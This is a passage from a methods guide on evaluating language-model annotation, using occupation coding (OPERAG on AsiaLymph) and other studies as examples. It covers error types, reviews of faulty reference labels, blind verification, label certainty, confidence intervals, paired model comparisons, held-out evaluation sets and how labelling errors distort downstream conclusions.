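Granularity errors call for a rule about the level of detail. A general instruction to be more or less specific won't help OPERAG much, because its listed errors are split almost evenly between too broad (3.9% of jobs) and too specific (3.5%), and fixing one kind would make the other worse. Rules for particular groups of jobs are more promising, such as "use 6110 if the description doesn't name a crop". Crop growers account for nearly all the listed answers that were too specific, so this rule could make a visible difference. Liu and colleagues suggest having a program check whether each label's depth fits the evidence.

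Confusion between neighbouring categories often suggests a problem with their definitions. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one author read 60 passages per category, all of which a model had marked as positive. One recurring mistake was that the model ignored exclusions in the definition, such as an instruction not to apply a label when a passage merely mentions a mentor's perspective. A researcher can add an exclusion if the definition lacks one, but if it is already there, a second check of the label may work better than a longer definition.

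*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested a check of this kind on medical codes. After a model proposes a code, a program looks up its siblings, its cousins (codes with the same grandparent) and related index entries, and the model then chooses among them. For Claude 3 Haiku, this raised F1 by up to 16 points. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 43.0 for exact matches, 49.6 when a match one level up counted and 53.8 when two levels up counted. The models are old, but the pattern is useful. Near misses were common, but most of the missing points came from other errors, which checking neighbouring codes can't fix.

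A model sometimes identifies the right category but writes the wrong code. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model wrote the correct description of the illness beside the wrong code. When Achananuparp and Lim tested seven models' recall of occupation titles and codes, accuracy was about 31 points lower for eight-digit codes than for two-digit ones, after adjusting for the model and the type of question. Asking for the description as well as the code reveals such errors, and a lookup table can correct them.

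Fixing errors caused by **missing context** takes more information, because rewording the prompt doesn't add missing facts such as the size of a company. Langezaal and colleagues suggest letting OPERAG search the web for the employer. Such errors can be common. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) had a model sort 1,028 mismatches between its codes for hospital notes and the codes in the billing records. The model attributed 24.9% of them to documentation gaps, typically a billing code that the note didn't seem to support.

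Retrieval failures can look like any kind of category error. OPERAG coded many people in 3439 (other administrative associate professionals) as managers of various kinds, but the search step had often missed the entry for 3439. The researcher should check whether the right entry was in the prompt before rewriting any definitions. Each ISCO-88 entry also lists jobs that belong elsewhere, and an embedding probably doesn't separate those from the jobs that belong, so the entry for field crop growers may also attract farm labourers. One possible fix is to remove this list from the text used for search but keep it in the version that the language model reads, where it helps to separate similar codes.

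Ghaffari and colleagues also tested whether errors sorted by type are more useful to a model than unsorted ones. They turned the mismatches from 25 labelled notes into short lessons, each with an error type. They put lessons about missed codes in the prompt of the agent that proposes codes, and lessons about wrong codes in the prompt of the agent that reviews them. On 150 other notes, the lessons raised F1 for procedure codes from 11.5% to 17.4%, while raw examples of the same mistakes raised it to 12.1%. For diagnosis codes, all the versions scored between 41.1% and 42.6%, and the gain from the sorted lessons was small enough to be chance. The result shows that some structure helped with procedure codes, but it doesn't show that the error types were right, because a model did the sorting and no professional coder checked it.

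## Whether the model, the label or the item is at fault

Sorting errors by type assumes the reference label is correct, but sometimes it isn't. The Gene Ontology reference set, for example, was missing 18 correct labels. Nakamura and colleagues list three explanations for any mismatch: the model is wrong, the expert is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one answer. An accuracy score counts all three as model errors, but a better prompt can fix only the first. If the expert is wrong, the label needs correcting. If more than one answer is possible, the item needs a clearer codebook or a second accepted answer.

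OPERAG's most common listed error, coding crop growers (6110) as field crop and vegetable growers (6111), shows how hard it can be to tell whether the model, the label or the item is at fault. The model's preference for detailed codes is one explanation, but Langezaal and colleagues note that coders in occupational health studies sometimes stop at a broader code to save time when the last digit wouldn't change the exposure estimate. If the AsiaLymph coders did this, some of OPERAG's 6111 codes are right and the reference labels are too broad. A description as short as "Farming" and "Planting" also fits both codes.

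Other AsiaLymph mismatches could have any of the same causes. Models tend to favour entries near the top of a list, and the entry for directors (1210) usually stood below those for general managers. An expert coder may give the same description different codes on different days, and one code in Taiwan's classification can correspond to several in ISCO-88. OPERAG and the reference labels differ on about 20,700 jobs, and someone would have to re-examine those jobs to find out how many mismatches each cause explains.

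### Reviewing the disagreements

The simplest way to find out whether the model or the label is wrong is to have people re-examine the items on which they differ. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a small review of this kind. OpenAI's o3-mini differed from the annotators on 35 records and GPT-4o on 31, with 20 records in common. The review found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 cases (29%) and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 (42%). Excluding those cases increased GPT-4o's lead over o3-mini from four errors to seven.

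Correcting the models' scores by the same amount could make them too high. The paper warns that nobody had checked the records on which the models and the annotators agreed, and both could be wrong there. Suppose a model matches the reference label on 900 of 1,000 items, and a review finds that the label was wrong and the model right on 30 of the other 100. The corrected accuracy appears to be 93%. If the reviewers also check a random 100 of the 900 matches and find two where the model and the label are both wrong, there are probably about 18 in all, and the estimate falls to 91.2%. Reviewing only the mismatches can raise a score but never lower it, so a fair correction also needs a random sample of the matches.

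Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, ran a larger review of models that answer questions about images. They were looking for questions on which a smaller model gave the benchmark's answer and a larger model from the same family didn't. To check whether the larger models had really failed, they had GPT-5.4 sort 1,300 of these cases into genuine errors, right answers in the wrong format, and questions with a bad or ambiguous label. Three of the authors then sorted 127 of the same cases by hand:

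| Judge | Cases | Genuine model error | Bad or ambiguous label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 127 | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Second author | 127 | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Third author | 127 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Majority of the three | 127 | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,300 | 97.4% | 2.6% |

Agreement among the three authors, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65. The bad labels were concentrated in a benchmark with known annotation problems and in questions that test specialist knowledge, where the official answer is sometimes debatable. Saxena and colleagues conclude that at least 84% of the cases were real model failures.

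The true share is probably higher for these 1,300 cases. The researchers deliberately included extra cases that one of their two model judges had flagged as badly labelled, which raises the share of bad labels among the 127. For the same reason, the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people question labels more readily than GPT-5.4 does.

The share of genuine errors could well be lower than 84% in an ordinary set of disagreements. In every case here, a second model had agreed with the benchmark's answer, which is some evidence that it was right. When a label is plainly wrong, good models tend to all disagree with it, which would have kept the question out of the sample. The three judges also had an interest in the result, because bad labels would have weakened their paper's main claim.

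The model judges are poor substitutes for the human judges. GPT-5.4 matched the majority verdict of the three authors on 88.2% of the 127 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 84.3%. Always answering "genuine error" would also have matched it on 84.3%. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it specified which answer was correct and warned against faulting a label just because the other answer seemed plausible.

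The review also doesn't show whether the label or the item is at fault, because "bad or ambiguous" is a single category. A benchmark's maintainers would correct a bad label, but they might drop an ambiguous question or accept two answers to it.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, uses annotators and a model only to find possible errors. An adjudicator then decides whether each one is real, in one version of the method by comparing the text with published medical sources. The adjudicator can use this outside evidence to overrule both the model and the annotators. This helps with facts such as a drug dose, but there is no outside source for checking which code fits the words "Farming" and "Planting".

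### Splitting the error rate

A review takes expert time for every disputed item. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a cheaper method that estimates how much of a model's error comes from the task without judging any single item. It applies to ordered scales:

1. Score the model against the reference labels. Call an error a boundary error if it is one step off, and a conceptual error if it is two or more steps off.
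2. Have people who didn't help to make the reference labels rate a sample of the same items from the same instructions, and count their errors in the same way.
3. Split each type of model error into a part that comes from the task and a part that comes from the model.

The reasoning is that if careful people also miss the reference label, the task itself must be ambiguous. If h is the human error rate and m is the model's, then

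task share = h × m / (h + m)

model share = m − task share = m² / (h + m)

Both are shares of all items. Here is an invented example, in which the model gets 65% of the items right:

| Type of error | Human error rate (h) | Model error rate (m) | Task share | Model share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 20% | 25% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| Conceptual | 5% | 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Of the model's 35 points of error, the method attributes 14.4 to the task and 20.6 to the model.

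Xu and colleagues tried this on four education datasets, with 150 items from each:

- **Bloom** sorts learning objectives into six levels of thinking skill.
- **MathDial** sorts a tutor's moves in a conversation into four types.
- **Uptake** rates, on three levels, how far a teacher builds on what a student said.
- **GUG** rates the grammar of language learners' sentences on four levels.

Two education graduate students rated 40 items per dataset. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four datasets, and nearly all of the improvement came from the model share. The task share differed by less than 1% between the two models and barely changed across five prompting methods. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the task share measures ambiguity that no model can remove, and suggest using it to predict the best score that prompting could reach.

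The formula doesn't support this conclusion well. If the model makes as many errors as people do, with h and m both 20%, the formula attributes 10 percentage points to the task and 10 to the model, although the natural reading is that all of the model's errors are due to the task. The model share, m² / (h + m), is zero only if the model makes no errors.

The stability of the task share may also come partly from the arithmetic. If h is small, h × m / (h + m) stays close to h whatever the model does. The table shows the task share for a weak model and for one that makes half as many errors:

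| Human error rate (h) | Task share when m = 40% | Task share when m = 20% | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 17.1% | 12.0% | 5.1 |

With a human error rate of 5%, halving the model's errors changes the task share by less than half a point, even if none of the items are ambiguous and the people simply made slips. When people make many errors, a stable task share shows only that the model's error rate for that type didn't change much.

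The task share also isn't a minimum error rate, because it falls as the model improves. When h and m are both 20%, the formula puts the task share at 10%. If that were a minimum, no model could exceed 90% accuracy. But a model with a 5% error rate would exceed it, and with h unchanged, the formula would then put the task share at 4%. Treating human agreement as the highest score a model can reach is the same mistake.

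The formula also uses only how often people and models err, not which items they get wrong. If people miss 20% of the items and the model misses 25%, both would miss about 5% of the items if their errors were independent, but the overlap should be much larger if ambiguity caused the errors. The models also rated the items that the students rated, so a researcher could count the overlap directly, but would need more ratings than this study collected. The main results use only 20 items per dataset, so one item changes a student's error rate by five percentage points, although samples of 30 and 40 items gave similar patterns.

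Sorting errors into boundary and conceptual ones may be more useful than attributing them to the task or the model. On Uptake, the students matched the reference labels least often, but their errors were mostly one step off, and adding 200 labelled examples improved the model considerably. On MathDial, they matched the labels most often, but their errors were mainly conceptual, and better prompting barely helped the model. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary for boundary errors and rewriting the definitions for conceptual ones. Four datasets are thin evidence for this. Types of tutoring move also have no obvious order, so on MathDial the distance between two labels may depend on how someone numbered them.

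### Comparing the labels blind

Someone who reviews a disagreement may defer to the answer marked as correct, or favour the answer that came from a person. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, removed both cues by hiding where the labels came from. Three trained coders and five models labelled 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had written to an AI assistant, using a codebook of 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". The human coders gave each message 1.52 codes on average.

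The models did badly by the usual comparison, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.30 between a model and a human coder, compared with about 0.52 between two human coders. But the two figures come from different sets of messages, 2,210 for the first and only 284 for the second. The human coders had also been through three rounds of calibration and agreed on how to handle borderline cases, while the models had only the written codebook.

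Liu and colleagues then brought in a verifier, an education researcher with teaching experience who had taken no part in the coding. The verifier saw 855 pairs of code lists, each pair for the same message and in random order, and could choose either list, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one list came from a human coder and the other from a model. The verifier chose one list over the other in 515 of these pairs, and preferred the human's list in 265 of them (51.5%). The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 56%, so a large preference for either side is unlikely.

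That average depends on which models took part:

| Model | Overlap with human coders | Decided pairs in which the verifier preferred the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The verifier preferred the model in 55% of decided pairs for the first three models together, and in 39% for the last two. A verifier who chose at random would also prefer the human about half the time overall, but would produce differences this large between the models only about three times in a thousand.

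The table also suggests that agreement with people is more informative than the paper's title implies. The three models that overlapped most with the human coders were also the three the verifier rated highest. The overlap scores helped separate stronger models from weaker ones, but were misleading about whether the stronger ones were worse than people.

Liu and colleagues also looked at codes that appeared on only one of the two lists, and counted how often the verifier chose the list that included the code. They found four patterns:

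| Pattern | Example | Verifier sided with the human who used the code | Verifier sided with the model that used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and models agree, and both uses hold up | Special Education | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with each other, but the verifier prefers the models' use | English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers the models' use | Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |
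| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers the people's use | Tiered Scaffolding (support adjusted to students' levels) | 86% | 27% |

In the second pattern, the coders seem to have applied the code too narrowly in the same way. A high agreement score can't reveal this, and scoring a model against the coders' consensus would penalise the model for correct answers. Liu and colleagues put 12 codes in the third pattern and 15 in the fourth, which is ordinary model error. Most of those 15 depend on a teaching purpose that the message implies without stating.

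The evidence for any single code is weak. The median code had only 18 contested pairs, so a few choices could move it from one pattern to another. The verifier also chose between whole lists, so a correct code could lose because its list also contained a bad one. Claude Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 gave somewhat longer lists than the human coders, so a verifier who preferred longer lists would have favoured them whatever codes they contained. Liu and colleagues could test this by counting how often the longer list won.

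The biggest limitation is that only one verifier judged the pairs. Since trained coders overlap by only 0.52 on these messages, a second verifier might well have made different choices, and nobody knows how often. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Their results show that a consensus can be questionable, but not that the coders were wrong about English language arts. Having two or three verifiers judge the same pairs would at least show how widely such preferences are shared.

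The design would suit occupation codes, where there is only one code on each side. A verifier would read the job description, see the reference code and OPERAG's code in random order, and choose one of four answers:

| Verifier's answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The reference code is better | The model is wrong |
| The model's code is better | The label is wrong |
| Both are adequate | The description allows two codes |
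| Neither is adequate | The model and the label are both wrong |

This would separate bad labels from ambiguous items, which Saxena and colleagues' categories don't do. The verifier would need whatever the original coders had, including the Chinese text and any information about the employer. Otherwise, a verifier who didn't know a company's size would accept both 1210 and 1314, although the original coder may have looked up the size and known that only one code was right.

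### Scoring by how certain the label is

Experts would still disagree on some items after repeated review. Dropping these items makes a test easier, but scoring them with the rest hides why the model fails. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping them and scoring them separately. Several experts label each item independently, and the majority label becomes the reference. The certainty of that label is the share of experts who chose it, so a label with three votes out of five has a certainty of 0.6. The researcher then groups the items by certainty and reports a score for each group.

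The certainty also roughly predicts how another expert would score. If three of five experts choose a label, a sixth will choose it about 60% of the time. Another expert's expected accuracy on a whole test is the average certainty. With 60 items at 1.0, 25 at 0.8 and 15 at 0.6, it is (60 + 20 + 9) / 100, or 89%.

Here are two invented models that both score 80% on that test:

| Certainty of the label | Items | Expected from another expert | Model A correct | Model B correct |
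| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 80 | 80 |

All five experts agreed on 12 of the items that Model B got wrong, and those are probably real mistakes. Model A got only two of those items wrong. Most of its errors are on items the experts disagreed on, so a researcher should look at the codebook before changing the model.

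Low certainty also makes it hard to tell a good labeller from a bad one. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that on 100 yes-or-no items with a certainty of 0.6, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. With a certainty of 0.9, the chance is 99%. Someone who tosses a coin scores about 50 on either set, so the expert does better by only about 10 points on average on the first set, compared with 40 on the second.

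They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had supplied the reference labels, and three others provided a fair human comparison, since they had no part in the majority vote. These are the accuracies for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Radiologists who chose the majority label | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% |
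| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% |

Gemini 3 looks nearly as good as a radiologist on the disputed X-rays, but it is 26 points behind on the clear ones. Problems with the labels or the items can't explain that gap.

Elangovan and colleagues' other main example is less convincing. For an enlarged heart, the overall F1 was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. On the 162 X-rays where all five agreed, the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, but only about six of these X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini 3 found four of them and raised about 13 false alarms, which lowers F1 sharply when there are so few positive cases. Its accuracy on the same X-rays was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists.

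The paper also reanalyses about 200,000 German mammograms. The human scores come from picking one of the reference labels at random, so human accuracy is 100% by definition wherever the doctors agreed. Scoring coders against a consensus they helped to make has the same flaw.

A model can score above the expected accuracy, just as it can score above human agreement. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of saying yes to a certain kind of item. The majority of five will be yes 68% of the time, so a model that always says yes scores 68%. A sixth expert, who varies like the others, scores only 54%. Richie and colleagues found that a model can score above human agreement. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance could explain this finding, but that is unlikely because Richie and colleagues averaged over 100 simulations.

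Certainty is also hard to measure with few experts. If each expert is equally likely to label an item yes or no, two experts will still agree on it half the time, three will be unanimous 25% of the time, and five 6% of the time. With two experts, the "certain" group therefore contains many items that aren't certain. A single label gives no information about certainty, and Elangovan and colleagues count an adjudicator's decision as just one more opinion.

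They consider the separate scores essential when the overall score is below 80%, and ask researchers to report the number of labels per item, the number of items in each group and the share of positive cases. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb for yes-or-no questions, and nearly every score on tasks with hundreds of categories falls below it.

Two centres coded each AsiaLymph job, so Langezaal and colleagues could report OPERAG's accuracy separately for jobs on which the centres agreed and jobs on which they didn't. The published figures already show that OPERAG made errors on the first group. It was correct on 42.6% of all jobs, and the centres agreed on 51% to 56%. Even if all its correct answers were for jobs the centres agreed on, it got at most 76% to 84% of those right. So if the final labels kept the codes that both centres gave, OPERAG got at least 16% of the undisputed jobs wrong.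 Ambiguity probably doesn't explain these errors, though some may have occurred because the coders had information that OPERAG lacked.

Collecting several expert labels for every item is expensive, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models as a sign of which texts are ambiguous. They measured it with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, a 12–1 split gives 0.14 and an 11–2 split gives 0.26. In the studies where humans agreed most, the average impurity was 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that split them. The measure is imperfect, because most of the models still gave the same answer on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less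 than people agree with each other, since they may disagree with the other models only because they are weak.

A split between human coders doesn't prove that a text is ambiguous, since one of them may have made a mistake. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, three coders answered yes-or-no questions, so whenever two disagreed, the third was necessarily in the majority. On these split texts, the models agreed with the third coder, and so with the majority, 66% of the time. They would have done so only about half the time if the texts were all toss-ups, so some of the splits were probably mistakes by the coder in the minority.

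For texts that stay ambiguous after the codebook has improved, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly discuss a topic, 50 clearly don't, and 20 are ambiguous, the share that discusses the topic is between 30% (counting all the ambiguous texts as no) and 50% (counting them all as yes). They advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a second answer is defensible, because missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while marking a clear one as ambiguous only widens it. They also have people check a random subset of the texts, because models that share a misreading would all agree on it.

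## Reporting the results

A score can be uncertain because texts are ambiguous or because the sample is small. A model that gets 7 of 10 items right scores 70%, but its accuracy on the whole collection could easily be 50% or 85%. Reports should therefore give a 95% confidence interval with each score. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

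### Intervals and sample size

The most familiar formula for an interval around a proportion p, measured on n items, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

It works badly on small samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the Wilson method for nearly all sample sizes. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

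(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | Familiar formula | Wilson method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

An accuracy of 109% is impossible, and ten correct answers don't prove that a model is never wrong. Intervals are wide with only ten incidents, so MIT treats differences of one or two incidents in the tracker's pilot as noise.

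To plan a sample, a researcher can turn the familiar formula around. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected proportion and d is the margin of error. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 246. Halving the margin takes four times as many items (984), while a margin of 10 points takes only 62. If the researcher has no idea what accuracy to expect, p = 0.5 gives the largest sample, 385 items for a margin of 5 points. A small collection needs fewer labels, because the sample covers more of it. For a collection of 1,000 texts, 198 labels do the work of 246.

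OPERAG's accuracy of 42.6% comes from 36,062 jobs, so its margin of error is about half a point. The margins for single codes are much larger. Half of the codes in AsiaLymph have 26 jobs or fewer. If a model got 11 of 26 right, the 95% confidence interval for that code would run from 26% to 61%.

The formulas also assume that the items are independent. One person can contribute several jobs to AsiaLymph, probably described in similar words, so a model that misreads one may misread the others, which would make the true margin wider than half a point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

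An interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar items. The second has a wider interval because a different sample might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A researcher who labels 246 texts to check whether a model can be trusted with 50,000 others needs the interval for the larger population.

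### Bootstrap intervals for kappa

Kappa isn't a simple proportion, since its chance agreement also varies from sample to sample. The bootstrap gets round this by using the sample as a stand-in for the whole collection:

1. Draw items at random from the sample until there are as many as in the original. Put each item back after drawing it, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
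2. Calculate kappa on the drawn items, including its chance agreement.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the kappas and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Each item has to keep both raters' labels when it is drawn, or the agreement is lost. In the invented skewed set of 100 jobs, two experts both said yes to 85, both said no to 5 and disagreed on 10. One draw might contain two jobs that both experts marked "no", and another might contain eight, counting repeats. If the experts disagree on ten jobs in both draws, agreement is 90% each time, but kappa is about 0.23 in the first and 0.56 in the second. Kappa therefore has a wide interval when one category is rare.

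The bootstrap also works for macro-F1, weighted kappa and the gap between a model's agreement with an expert and the experts' agreement with each other. When items come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with paraphrases of one question, and excerpts from one doctor's conversation with a patient should be drawn together too. The bootstrap is unreliable for very small samples. If a model gets ten out of ten right, every draw also scores 100%, so the interval has no width.

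### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models label the same 500 items (the counts are invented):

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A right | 360 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 80 |

Model A scores 80% and Model B 76%. If the two scores came from different items, the interval for the 4-point difference would run from −1.1 to 9.1, so the models might be equally good. But both models found many of the same items easy or hard, and a paired comparison uses this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it gives a more sensitive test at no extra cost. The variance of the difference is

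variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the models tend to succeed on the same items. Here it narrows the interval to 1.0–7.0 points, which excludes zero.

A permutation test supports the same conclusion. For each item, a program swaps the two models' results with probability one half, and it repeats this for the whole set thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the difference between the models is at least as large as the real one. Only the 60 items that exactly one model got right can affect the result. If the models were equally good, a split of 40 to 20 or wider would occur about 1.3% of the time.

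Comparing many models makes chance differences more likely. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a program that turns a table of per-item results into a full claim, with the difference, its interval, the p-value from a paired permutation test and the number of items. Chandrahas used it on a public ranking of nine models, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for these 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.14% for 36. Model A's lead, with a p-value of 1.3%, would then not be significant.

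### Fresh items for the final score

A researcher who tries several prompts on the same items and keeps the best one is partly choosing the luckiest. Suppose six prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and make their mistakes independently. On ten items, the best of the six will score 87% on average. On 246 items, it will score about 74%. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the gain from luck is smaller, but the best prompt's score is still too high. Reading the errors and rewriting the prompt to fix them adds a second bias, because the new wording may work only on those items.

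The remedy is to measure the final score on items that played no part in the revisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, calls a failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in adjusting prompts and settings. It suggests three separate sets:

- **An exploratory set** of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
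- **A tuning set** of 70% to 80% of the items, for revising prompts and settings.
- **An evaluation set** of 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the revisions are over.

Setting aside 20 to 30% of 300 expert labels leaves 60 to 90 items for the final score, which gives a margin of 8 to 10 points at 80% accuracy. The guide describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. For a labelling task, it makes more sense to set aside as many items as the final margin requires, such as 246 for a margin of 5 points, and tune on the rest.

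A researcher can use an evaluation set only once. If they change the prompt after a disappointing score and score the same items again, those items have become tuning items. Someone who expects several rounds can divide the held-back items into batches and use a new batch each round.

Developers can also contaminate a test by training a model on it, which is a risk with any published set of labels. In July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. AsiaLymph isn't public either, and researchers have to request it from the original study, so OPERAG's language model probably wasn't trained on the expert codes.

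### Averages over items and over categories

Langezaal and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.39 for OPERAG. Macro-F1 counts every code equally, and OPERAG has an F1 of zero on 55 rare codes. If the average covers all 389 codes in the data, the other 334 codes have an average F1 of about 0.45.

OPERAG's accuracy and macro-F1 are close because two different failures happen to lower them by similar amounts. The 55 rare codes lower macro-F1. Three common codes, crop growers (6110), other administrative associate professionals (3439) and directors (1210), lower accuracy, because they make up 14.6% of the jobs and OPERAG codes fewer than 4% of each correctly. Its accuracy on all the other jobs is about 49%. Langezaal and colleagues instead take the small gap between the two scores as a sign that OPERAG doesn't favour common codes.

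The scores for single major groups separate the two effects better:

| Major group | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Legislators, senior officials and managers | 13.6% | 0.31 |
| 2: Professionals | 69.8% | 0.58 |
| 3: Technicians and associate professionals | 27.8% | 0.48 |
| 6: Skilled agricultural and fishery workers | 23.3% | 0.38 |

More than half the jobs in group 6 belong to 6110. OPERAG gets about 47% of the other jobs right, which its accuracy of 23.3% for the whole group doesn't show.

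Accuracy is the better guide if the labels will be used to calculate a total, such as the number of farm workers in a study. Macro-F1 is better if the researcher will study each occupation separately, including rare ones. A report should give both, along with the number of categories in the macro average. OPERAG's macro-F1 would fall from 0.39 to 0.28 if the average also included the ISCO-88 codes that no AsiaLymph job has, scored as zero. Some papers report micro-F1, which pools the counts from all categories before calculating F1. In a single-label task this equals accuracy, because each wrong answer is one false positive for the code the model gave and one false negative for the right code, so there is no need to report both.

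### What an error costs

Xu and colleagues point out that the harm an annotation error does depends on how severe it is and on how researchers use the label. Langezaal and colleagues also tested how well OPERAG's codes estimate exposure to hazards. For each job, they looked up the expert's code and OPERAG's code in ALOHA+, the matrix for dusts, fumes and chemicals, which rates occupations from 0 (no exposure) to 2 (high) for twelve kinds of hazard. They then checked whether both codes gave the same result for whether the worker was exposed at all.

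The exposures agreed for 89.9% to 98.6% of jobs across the twelve hazards, and for 92.0% on a second matrix, for electric shocks. OPERAG can assign the wrong occupation code but the right exposure, because many occupations share the same exposure and many have none.

But most workers aren't exposed to most hazards, so a program could score well by answering "unexposed" every time. Langezaal and colleagues therefore also report accuracy only for the jobs that are exposed according to the expert's code. Here are five of the hazards, with the score of a program that always answers "unexposed" added for comparison:

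| Hazard | Exposed jobs | OPERAG, all jobs | Always "unexposed", all jobs | OPERAG, exposed jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbicides | 4,203 | 98.6% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| Vapours, gases, dust and fumes | 22,093 | 92.8% | 38.7% | 94.3% |
| Metals | 4,305 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| Chlorinated solvents | 4,046 | 93.9% | 88.8% | 76.2% |
| Aromatic solvents | 8,635 | 89.9% | 76.1% | 72.7% |

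OPERAG misses more than a quarter of the jobs exposed to aromatic solvents. For electric shocks, its accuracy among exposed jobs was 83.7%.

These misses would distort a study of disease. The figures for aromatic solvents imply that OPERAG labels about 2,360 exposed jobs as unexposed and about 1,280 unexposed jobs as exposed. If the solvents doubled the risk of an illness from 10 cases per 1,000 workers to 20, and OPERAG's errors were unrelated to who falls ill, the group it labels as exposed would have about 18.3 cases per 1,000 because it includes some unexposed workers. The other group would have about 10.8 because it includes some exposed workers. The researcher would see a risk 1.7 times as high instead of twice as high. With a weaker effect or a smaller study, the researcher might miss the link.

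The same codes are therefore good enough for studying herbicides but doubtful for studying solvents. A report should score the labels on the quantity the study will use, and separately for the group that matters most.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

Political and social scientists often use labels to compare two groups of texts, for instance to see whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such comparisons with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They ran each comparison once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if its labels gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none, gave none where the human labels gave one, or gave one in the opposite direction.

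GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of comparison gives 31%, which Baumann and colleagues call the risk of "LLM hacking". This risk was about 50% for the smallest models, only slightly below the 53% for labels assigned at random.

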